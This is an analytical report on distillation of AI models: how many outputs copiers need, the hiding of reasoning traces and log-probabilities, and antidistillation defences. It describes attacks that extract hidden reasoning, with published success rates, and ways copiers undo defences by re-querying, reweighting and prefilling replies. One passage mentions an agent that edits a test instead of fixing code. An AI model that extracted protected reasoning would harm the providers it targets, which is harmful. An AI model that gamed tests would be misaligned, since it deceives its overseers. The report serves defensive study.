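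Large datasets also help students that small ones barely improve. The 17,000 examples from Bespoke Labs left the 7-billion-parameter student at 14.3% on AIME 2024, no better than before training. Llama-3.1-8B, which had hardly improved in Li and colleagues' experiments, went from 4.7% to 37.0% with 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. More data can partly make up for a weak starting point, which is one reason to expect broad copying to take more outputs than drawing out a skill the student almost has.

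### Why a stronger teacher may not help

Guha and colleagues got their best results from QwQ-32B, which was not the strongest model available. R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. The student's average score was 2.6 points higher when QwQ rather than R1 answered the mathematics questions, and 1.9 points higher when QwQ answered the code questions.

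The team also tried a closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, on the 1,000 questions of the *s1* dataset. A student trained on Claude's answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, while students trained on answers from Gemini or R1 both scored 56.7%. This gap is unsurprising, because Claude was weaker at mathematics. But Claude scored somewhat higher than R1 on GPQA (about 76% against 71.5%), and its student still scored lower than R1's (51.5% against 63.6%).

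Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, writes that the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". If so, a query cap on a leading closed model protects less than it appears to, because a copier may do as well with an open model that has no cap. Lambert makes an exception for fields where closed models are far ahead, such as the physics tested by the CritPt benchmark. There, a first set of answers from a leading model could give a student model a start that no open teacher can offer.

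A student may be unable to imitate a teacher that is much more capable. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this in a controlled setting in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss $L_S$ on ordinary text, where a lower loss means better prediction.

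$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens in its distillation data. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens, and the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's predicted loss only through $L_T$. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

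The last bracket, with its exponent, measures how hard the student finds it to imitate anything. Call it $G$. It shrinks as the student grows or gets more data, but for a student of fixed size it levels off, because extra tokens reduce only the $B$ term. The middle bracket approaches 1 when the teacher is much stronger than the student, and the formula then simplifies to

$$L_S\approx L_T+\frac{G}{L_T^{c_0}}$$

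A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. Suppose, for illustration, that $c_0=2$ and the teacher's loss improves from 2.0 to 1.8. The loss of a capable student with $G=2$ then falls from 2.50 to 2.42, but the loss of a weaker student with $G=6$ rises from 3.50 to 3.65. Busbridge and colleagues call this effect the capacity gap. Since more data lowers $G$, a tight query cap might leave a student unable to benefit from the best teacher, even if the student's developer has access to that teacher.

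However, the formula can't supply a number for a query cap. It describes students trained from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, which closed models rarely reveal, and it predicts loss on web text rather than test scores. The capacity gap may not explain QwQ's advantage over R1 either, since the two models' traces also differ in form. The experiments do show that starting from scratch would take a lot of data. By the usual rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a student with 7 billion parameters would need about 140 billion tokens, at least ten times as many as OpenThoughts3 contains. Given enough data or computing power, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation, so a copier has little reason to distil abilities that an open model already has.

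### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023, broad copying looked much less promising. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* describes open models fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought well of these models because their answers were fluent, confident and well organised, but they seemed no better than their base models on standard benchmarks. Those trained to imitate ChatGPT across many subjects didn't improve on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and some got worse. Training on more examples brought their style closer to ChatGPT's but didn't fix this.

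Fine-tuning data has changed a lot since then, mainly in length. The table uses Lambert's approximate counts, except for the R1 row and the upper figures for OpenThoughts3.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 804,745 | 4.3 billion | 5,400 |
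| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10–14 billion | 8,300–11,600 |

OpenThoughts3 has 23 times as many examples as Alpaca and at least 1,000 times as many tokens. Most of the additional text is reasoning. Guha and colleagues tested how much the reasoning matters by removing the self-correction from 12,000 examples, which cut the average trace from 11,600 tokens to about 300. The student's AIME score fell from 34.0% to 5.0%, below the 15.0% it had scored with no training.

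Better base models have also helped. DeepSeek gave all six of its students the same examples, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Size was not the only factor, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0%, about the same as a Qwen model with 14 billion. A fixed number of outputs therefore produces a more capable student as open models improve, and a cap based on the students of 2025 will probably be too loose for later ones.

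The 2023 result still seems to hold for facts. The student distilled from R1 was far better at mathematics than Alibaba's version of the same model, but slightly worse on PopQA. A likely reason is that a student can apply one method to thousands of new problems, but can learn an obscure fact only if it appears in the training data. Copying a teacher's knowledge through its answers would take far more queries than copying its reasoning.

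### What a copier still has to supply

Before any fine-tuning, Olmo 3 was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so 10 billion tokens of collected outputs would be less than 0.2% of that amount. Developing the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips and cost about $2.75 million. Pre-training and the stages just after it took 47 of those days. A copier can skip this expense by downloading an open model, as DeepSeek did for its student models, but the result then depends on how good that model is.

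A developer with far more outputs than it needs for fine-tuning could use the rest in mid-training, a shorter stage that follows pre-training and concentrates on useful skills. Olmo's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, including some reasoning traces.

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which consist of tasks and the software that runs and checks the student's attempts. Lambert thinks getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set, especially prompts with environments for later reinforcement learning. A model can do some of this work. DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs to generate tests for 7,655 competition programming problems that came without them, then ran known correct and incorrect solutions to weed out the bad tests. DeepSeek still needed the problems, the known solutions and the means to run the code.

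Reinforcement learning takes much more computing than collecting examples. DeepSeek used about 101,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no worked examples, 20 times as many as it used to create the 800,000 examples. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A smaller model learned more from the collected outputs than from a larger number of its own attempts. DeepSeek also gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. At 512 attempts a step, the model made over 5 million attempts and reached 47.0% on AIME. The same base model reached 72.6% when trained to imitate R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective for small models, but that advancing the frontier may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

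Newer training methods rely less on saved text. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, several leading open developers now train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merge them into one model. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists. During merging, the general model generates its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This requires access to the specialist's probabilities, so a closed model's saved answers can't replace the specialist at this stage, although they could help to train one.

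Lambert argues that distillation contributes less to a model's final performance than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. He writes that an enormous amount of work remains after the first fine-tuning before a model approaches the best open ones. CNAS argues instead that gains from a better teacher compound, because a student that starts out stronger can solve harder problems in reinforcement learning and so learn more from it. Both could be right if the teacher's outputs are a smaller share of the work but still save time at the start. Nobody outside the companies has measured the effect directly. CNAS points out that this would require training the same large model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

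### An estimated range

Broadly improving a good open model's reasoning seems to take between 100,000 and a few million exchanges, or roughly 1 to 30 billion tokens. The low end comes from the OpenThoughts student, which achieved most of its improvement in mathematics and science with 100,000 examples of around 10,000 tokens each. The high end allows for programming, where performance was still improving at 1.2 million examples, and for answers the copier discards. Lambert's more recent estimate for fine-tuning sets, on the order of a million prompts, falls in the middle of this range.

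Copying agent skills could take more requests. At 20 model calls each, the 313,000 software sessions that Ludwig and colleagues used would come to about 6 million requests. A copier who also wanted reasoning, chat and instruction following might make 10 million, though no published experiment has tested that combination.

This range could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Better question selection has already cut the number of outputs needed about tenfold in some subjects, and stronger base models should cut it further. But a copier may need more outputs than estimated if it can't see the teacher's full reasoning, or if it wants to match the teacher rather than just greatly improve the student. None of these students matched its teacher in every area.

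Even so, broad copying appears to need about 100 times as many outputs as the narrow copying that needs the fewest. A cap of 10,000 exchanges would limit a single account to a tenth of the low estimate for broad copying, but would still let it collect ten sets of a thousand worked solutions. Without such a cap, a customer could collect 10 billion tokens in a week even at the rate limit of OpenAI's lowest paid tier, if its spending limit allowed it. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000.

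## How much does hiding reasoning and token probabilities protect a model?

The low counts in the last two sections come mainly from teachers whose full reasoning the copier could read. Customers of the leading closed models now see only summaries of the reasoning and few or no token probabilities, which makes each query less useful to a copier. This protection is partial, because a copier with enough computing power may be able to rebuild rough reasoning from the summaries and use reinforcement learning to make up much of the difference.

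### What each kind of output can teach

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a bare answer gives a student at most $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits of information. For longer text, a rough ceiling is the student's total surprise at the text before training:

$$I=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log_2 p(\hat t_j\mid s,\hat t_{<j})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the untrained student gives to each token the teacher wrote. If the tokens of a 10,000-token trace average half a bit each, the trace contains 5,000 bits, 500 times as many as the answer contains. Many of those bits only encode phrasing, so the difference in useful content is smaller.

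A student model that imitates only final answers doesn't learn how to reach them. Li and colleagues found that even training on written-up solutions made their student worse when the reasoning was left out. But final answers are still useful for grading a student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, and a provider can't hide them without making its model useless.

A summary gives the main steps but leaves out most of the working. A full trace also includes the false starts and checks. In Guha and colleagues' experiment, traces without them did more harm than good.

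| Output | What the student can see | Main use to a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | The result | Marking the student's own attempts |
| Summary | The main steps | An outline for rebuilding the reasoning |
| Full trace | The working, mistakes and checks | Text to imitate |
| Log-probabilities | The teacher's alternatives at each token | Learning more from the same text |

### Log-probabilities

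Log-probabilities came under restriction early, partly because they can expose the inside of a model. A language model produces its raw scores for the next token by multiplying a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a fixed matrix $W$:

$$z=Wh$$

The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary and $d$ columns. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while $d$ is only a few thousand, so the 100,000 scores can't vary independently. Anyone who collects more than $d$ full sets of scores can work out $d$ by counting how many are linearly independent.

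Two research teams put this into practice in 2024. Carlini and colleagues recovered the matrix $W$ of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that $d$ was about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI restricted the combined use of log-probabilities and a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

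One matrix is a small part of a model and gives a copier none of the model's abilities. The restriction matters for distillation because it leaves the copier with only text. The copier then usually needs more queries for the same result, but the restriction doesn't seem to make any ability impossible to copy, since the best method in the first section's mathematics experiment used only text.

Withholding log-probabilities also means that honest researchers need more queries. Suppose a model would answer "yes" to a question 30% of the time. A researcher with log-probabilities could read that figure off a single response. Without them, the researcher has to estimate it by repeating the question $n$ times. The standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/n}$, which falls to 3 percentage points only after about 230 repeats. A provider that withholds log-probabilities should therefore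 expect some researchers to need a higher query cap.

### From full traces to summaries

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning with o1, which it launched in September 2024. Customers saw only a summary. OpenAI said it did this for the user's experience, for competitive advantage and to keep the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble.

Other developers were more open at first. DeepSeek's R1 shows its full traces, and early reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude did too, which let Muennighoff and colleagues collect Gemini's for *s1*. By 2026 the three largest American providers all returned summaries instead. Javaheri and colleagues found Claude's summaries the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose, while Gemini's contained many human-sounding remarks and a lot of checking.

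People who copy closed models want the hidden reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of seeking Claude's reasoning in particular. Outsiders have extracted hidden reasoning from closed models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organised effort to do so that began in July 2026.

### Students trained on summaries and on full traces

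OpenAI measured how much the full reasoning text helps a student model and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. The details here come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that customers see and the other on the full traces. Both copies went through a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

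OpenAI scored the students on two security tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The largest reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reasoning budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
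| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, the student trained on full traces always did better than the one trained on summaries. Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on the gap, which widened from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench and narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro. But even a little reinforcement learning improved both students so much that the one trained on summaries then scored well above what the one trained on full traces had scored without it.

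Oddly, the summaries worked better than the full traces at the small budget, possibly because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens before it finishes. OpenAI concludes that protecting full traces limits the transfer of ability, because even traces from permitted security work can teach skills that extend beyond that work. The company plans to repeat the comparison with other students and training methods, which seems necessary because the size of the gap depended so much on the test and the budget.

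Anthropic has made a similar comparison in software repair. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The test has 500 problems, so the difference amounts to 43 problems. Its standard error, if the two scores were independent, would be about

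$$\sqrt{\frac{0.804\times0.196+0.718\times0.282}{500}}\approx 2.7\text{ points}$$

The 8.6-point gap is three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of problems. Still, the student trained on summaries solved 89% as many problems as the student trained on full traces. Some of that ability must have existed before training, and we would need the untrained student's score to separate it from what training added.

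Both companies trained their weaker student on the summaries as they stood. A copier has no reason to stop there.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Javaheri and colleagues tested a more laborious way of copying, in which a weak open model uses each summary and final answer to write a plausible full trace. The student trains on these approximate traces and then goes through reinforcement learning. The traces don't have to match what the teacher wrote, as long as they prepare the student for reinforcement learning about as well as the real ones would.

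The idea of pass@$k$ explains why rough preparation may be enough. It is the average chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. For $M$ problems, where $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose one student always solves half the problems and never solves the others, so its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 50%. A second student solves each problem one time in five, so its pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@16 is $1-0.8^{16}\approx 97\%$. Despite its lower accuracy, the second student is probably the better candidate for reinforcement learning, because on nearly every problem it produces some correct attempts that training can reinforce.

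The reinforcement learning algorithm in the Oxford experiments compares a student's attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, none is better than the average and the student learns nothing from that problem. A student with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt has about a 3% chance of at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the chance of at least one correct solution rises to about 56%. The student still fails 19 times out of 20, so a test of its accuracy straight after distillation would show little change.

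Distillation tends to have this effect because of its loss function. The loss for a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gave the teacher's token. The loss is 6.9 when $p$ is 0.1% and 2.3 when $p$ is 10%, so training pushes the student hardest toward steps it would almost never have taken. The student spreads its probability over more approaches, including some bad ones, so it may make more mistakes. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the approaches that work.

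The first summary experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning as the teacher and the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 as the student. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model summarised the teacher's traces, keeping each step and the key results but dropping the full derivations. The chat version of the same Llama model then wrote the approximate traces. Because the teacher was open, the real traces were available for comparison.

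Right after distillation, the student trained on approximate traces did worse than the student trained on real ones. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on the MATH500 and Minerva mathematics problems. Both also did clearly better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, so the gap did not close simply because reinforcement learning had made the teacher's contribution irrelevant.

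Javaheri and colleagues then used summaries from three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini they also had full traces, and again the two kinds of student performed about equally after reinforcement learning. They had no full traces from Gemini, so they inferred its result from the others. Before publishing, they told all three companies what they had found.

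If this holds generally, many existing tests overstate how well defences work. Javaheri and colleagues say that all earlier studies they know of, including Anthropic's tests in its August 2026 risk report, measured students straight after distillation. A defence that lowers a student's score at that point may not lower it after a few more days of training.

These results may not generalise far. Every task was mathematics, and no student that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones. They also avoided the companies' strongest models, partly for safety reasons. The claim of no gap applies mainly to the two harder problem sets. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, students trained on approximate traces sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities.

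The difficulty of the problems may matter even more than the size of the student. A weak model can fill in the missing algebra between two steps of a school competition problem, but it may be unable to reconstruct what a leading model tried and rejected over hundreds of thousands of tokens while looking for a flaw in a browser. That would fit OpenAI's results, where full traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning when the student had room to reason at length. But OpenAI's students also had only a little reinforcement learning, and none of them trained on rebuilt traces, so the two sets of experiments don't directly contradict each other. Testing this would require training a large student on rebuilt traces of security or software work, followed by a long reinforcement learning run, which neither set of experiments did.

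Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to extend to agents, since an agent's visible actions reveal a lot about its reasoning even when the text between them is hidden. They also doubt that providers can solve the problem by cutting summaries further, because a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, as does someone training a model to write proofs. In a narrow field, a provider can reasonably refuse whole categories of request, as Anthropic does with cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5. Summaries still have some value because they prevent the reasoning from leaking passwords or other sensitive text and force a copier to do extra processing.

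### How well the traces stay hidden

Showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning offers no protection if a copier can still get the full trace. OpenAI tested whether attackers could do this by using six AI models as the attackers. These models had access only to what an outside customer would see, and they adapted their approach to the target's responses.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
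|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are average success rates. The newer model has been trained to refuse such requests, and separate classifiers (models that sort text into categories) check its inputs and outputs. The two columns differ in both the model and the defences, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has started adding some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra too.

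A lower success rate makes any query cap more restrictive. An earlier section estimated the queries needed for $K$ training examples as $K/(ab)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the fractions that survive checking and selection. If each attempt to get a full trace succeeds with probability $r$, the estimate becomes

$$Q=\frac{K}{a\,b\,r}$$

With $a=b=1$, collecting 1,000 traces takes about 1,850 attempts if 54.0% succeed and 500,000 if 0.2% do. Under a cap of 10,000 requests, one account could collect about 5,400 traces from the older model and 20 from the newer one. At the 0.9% rate for current questions it would collect 90, still far too few for the *s1* recipe. This is the clearest case so far of a cap and another defence working much better together than either would alone.

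The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may not be true of real attackers. Someone who finds an approach that works can reuse it until the provider notices. One of the six attackers could also have done much better than the average. OpenAI tested its own product with attackers it chose, and a determined group with months to work might find something these attackers missed.

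Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reports early evidence from real use suggesting that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data. This figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which is now "10 to 100 times lower", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story.

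Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers evade detection, the total omits their tokens, and a defence that led more of them to do so would look more effective than it was. The measure also omits what distillers can still learn from answers and summaries. And a large campaign could still collect enough traces to train a student. If it would have collected a million full traces without the defence, a 90% cut would leave it with 100,000, about the number that gave the OpenThoughts student most of its improvement in mathematics and science. A 99% cut would leave it with 10,000, ten times the size of the *s1* training set.

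The autumn 2026 defences probably make full reasoning traces much harder to collect in bulk. The evidence that this stops student models from learning is weaker, because that depends on how well the summaries substitute for full traces.

### The burden on developers and researchers

The new defences require some honest customers to change their software. Claude's API returns hidden reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if the earlier messages, tools or instructions have changed. The rule applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts.

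Programs that shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or swap tools halfway through a task may need rewriting. Anthropic offers other ways to make the most common of these changes, and says leaving conversations unchanged can also reduce costs because the API can reuse more of its earlier work. Developers can instead drop the affected reasoning and carry on, but this can greatly increase output tokens. OpenAI's newer models drop the reasoning automatically, which can make a task slower and more expensive and sometimes lowers answer quality.

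These rules could interfere with research on agents. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether an agent would have behaved differently if one earlier message had contained a warning. The obvious test is to change that message and rerun the rest of the session. Under the new rules, the agent would continue without its earlier reasoning, so the experimenter would be changing two things at once. On several Claude models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, so a second laboratory that tried to continue a shared session would have the same problem. However, this restriction also protects private information in transcripts that people share or leak.

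False alarms are another drawback. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. That is negligible for a chat user, but an agent session of 20 calls would have up to a $1-0.999^{20}\approx 2\%$ chance of at least one wrongly blocked request, if the errors were independent. Researchers who study how models reason may well be wrongly blocked more often than average, since their questions look more like a copier's. Since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, and accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter usage limits. OpenAI has published no comparable error rate, according to 日本時事新聞.

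Hiding reasoning does the most harm to people who need to read it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them to work out why an agent went wrong. He accepts that the written reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign of trouble and that seeing it may let someone stop an agent before it does damage.

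A summary can lose the detail that matters. An agent might write that a test is inconvenient and that it will change the test instead of fixing the code, and the summary might read "updated the tests". The provider can still check the full text, but an outside researcher has to trust the provider's account of its own model. This is a serious weakness if the research is meant to find problems the provider has missed or has little incentive to report.

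A controlled research environment could reduce the conflict by letting researchers read full traces inside it. Its export rules would have to treat traces differently from other material. A thousand traces would fit in an ordinary file and be enough for the *s1* recipe, whereas a table of scores computed from a million traces would give a copier very little to train on.

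## Can a provider alter its outputs so that other models learn less from them?

A provider can alter its outputs so that other models learn less from them, provided the copier trains on the altered text as it arrives. In one set of tests, the score of the copier's model fell by 23 points, while the score of the provider's model fell by 5. But a copier can undo much of the damage by cleaning the text, training on only selected parts of it, or querying the model again. Honest users who receive the altered text may not know it was altered.

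The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), partly because providers hide their models' reasoning for fear of copying. The provider shows the full reasoning trace but chooses its words so that a student model trained on it learns less.

### How antidistillation sampling chooses a token

A provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in. It picks a task to protect, such as school mathematics, and measures the stand-in's loss $\ell$ on examples of that task. Before serving any customers, it computes the gradient $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the stand-in's weights. The gradient is the direction that raises the loss fastest, so moving the weights slightly along $g$ produces a copy of the stand-in that is slightly worse at mathematics.

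Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the provider compares the stand-in with its damaged copy:

$$\hat\Delta(k)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(k\mid s,t_{<j})-\log p_{\theta}(k\mid s,t_{<j})}{\epsilon}$$

It then draws the token from an adjusted distribution:

$$\Pr(k)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log q(k\mid s,t_{<j})}{T}+\lambda\hat\Delta(k)\right)$$

Here $k$ is a candidate token, $s$ is the prompt and $t_{<j}$ is the text so far. The teacher gives $k$ probability $q$, and the stand-in gives it $p_\theta$. The step $\epsilon$ is tiny (0.0001 in the experiments), $T$ is the temperature, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The provider sets the strength of the defence with $\lambda$, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary sampling. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, although it raises the scores of tokens that would harm a student.

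The comparison works because of a symmetry. Training the stand-in on token $k$ moves its weights along $\nabla\log p_\theta(k)$, which changes its loss in proportion to

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta(k)$$

The same product gives the rate at which the stand-in's log-probability for $k$ changes as its weights move along $g$. So the tokens that the damaged copy favours are the ones that would damage the stand-in if it trained on them. This shortcut takes two runs of a small model, whereas checking directly would take a training step and a new measurement of the loss for every token in the vocabulary.

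Suppose the teacher is about to begin a solution, with $T=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The numbers are made up.

| Token | Teacher's probability | $\hat\Delta$ | Weight before scaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 60% | −2 | $0.6\times e^{-1}=0.22$ | 28% |
| "Okay" | 30% | 0 | $0.3\times e^{0}=0.30$ | 38% |
| "Stingy" | 10% | +2 | $0.1\times e^{1}=0.27$ | 34% |

A value of −2 would mean that the stand-in's probability for "First" dropped from 50% to about 49.99% over a step of 0.0001. The probability of the useless "Stingy" rises from one in ten to one in three. A single odd word does little harm, but the teacher samples every token this way, and each one affects the text that follows.

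Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as a stand-in for the student. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's text worse for training. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its pre-distillation score only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%.

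That is a much better trade, but the teacher still loses a lot of accuracy. In later tests, the same teacher scored about 87% on GSM8K with no defence, so at 70% it makes more than twice as many mistakes. Its reasoning also gets worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. At 82% accuracy, one published trace reads almost normally until a stray "Stingy Betty" near the end. At 71%, another opens with "XML-Rpc" and the word "fiber" over and over, then includes a refusal to discuss the price of paintings before solving the problem correctly.

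### Retraining, blending and rewriting

Antidistillation sampling needs extra computation for every token. *DOGe* (defensive output generation; Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the defence into the teacher. It retrains only the final layer, which produces the token scores, for 100 steps. The training rewards correct output and, on reasoning tokens only, predictions that differ from those of stand-in students. The provider can keep two versions of the layer and swap them as needed.

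After DOGe training, a 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on ARC, a test of commonsense reasoning. A small Gemma student scored 22.7 points lower on GSM8K and 31.7 lower on ARC, although the defensive training had used only mathematics problems. The baseline for the student's drops is unclear, because the paper describes the comparison student in one place as distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as not distilled at all. Roughly tripling the defence's strength setting brought both teacher and student scores close to zero.

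Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, propose a cheaper change at the moment of sampling, called Product-of-Experts. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student:

$$\Pr(k)\propto q(k)^{1-\gamma}\,p_\theta(k)^{\gamma}$$

The blend suppresses tokens to which the teacher assigns much higher probability than the student does, on the theory that those carry the most new information. For example, if $\gamma=0.65$ and the teacher gives token A 50% and token B 40%, while the stand-in for the student gives them 1% and 50%, then token A goes from slightly more likely than token B to about 12 times less likely. The drawback is that the provider is making its model write more like a weaker one.

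A provider can also have another model rewrite the teacher's finished trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose rewriting instructions and kept those that most reduced the scores of stand-in student models. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3% and left it below 20% on both mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

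The teacher's gain is probably an artefact of the set-up. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, while the rewriter, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rewriter correcting the teacher's errors. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. Ma and colleagues also tried to remove the harm to students by paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training, but this made the students perform even worse.

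### What a more careful copier gets back

Most tests of these defences assume that a copier asks each question once and trains equally on every answer. Allouah and colleagues also trained a second kind of student, which gives more weight to useful traces. It estimates how much a training step on each trace would help on a separate set of problems, then weights the trace by an exponential of that estimate, so repetitive nonsense gets almost no weight. This takes extra computation but no extra queries.

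| Defence (GSM8K) | Teacher's score | Student, equal weights | Student, useful traces weighted up | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Weighting recovered 18 of the 23 points that antidistillation sampling had taken from the student. Against this student, the defence lowers the provider's accuracy by about 5 points and nearly triples generation time, while making the student about 5 points worse. Product-of-Experts did slightly better with less computing, and a language model grader rated its traces easier to check. The pattern on the MATH problems was similar but noisier. This student could only choose among traces it already had, so a copier able to ask more questions might recover more.

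Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that calling a defence "broken" has no meaning until someone specifies what the attacker can do. They specify this with a query budget $Q$ (how many requests the attacker can make), a data budget $D$ (how many different prompts the attacker has) and an interface profile (what the API lets a user send and see). Earlier work had mostly set $Q=D$ without comment.

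Their own tests of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 school mathematics problems. Deleting repeated passages from the traces raised the student's score well above the published figure without any extra queries. At the three mildest settings, a budget of $2D$, or about 10,500 queries, almost fully restored normal distillation, because the attacker could ask again when an answer was wrong. Using an API feature that let the attacker begin the teacher's reply with the word "First" added about 5 points more. Anthropic has removed that feature from its recent models, but DeepSeek still offers it.

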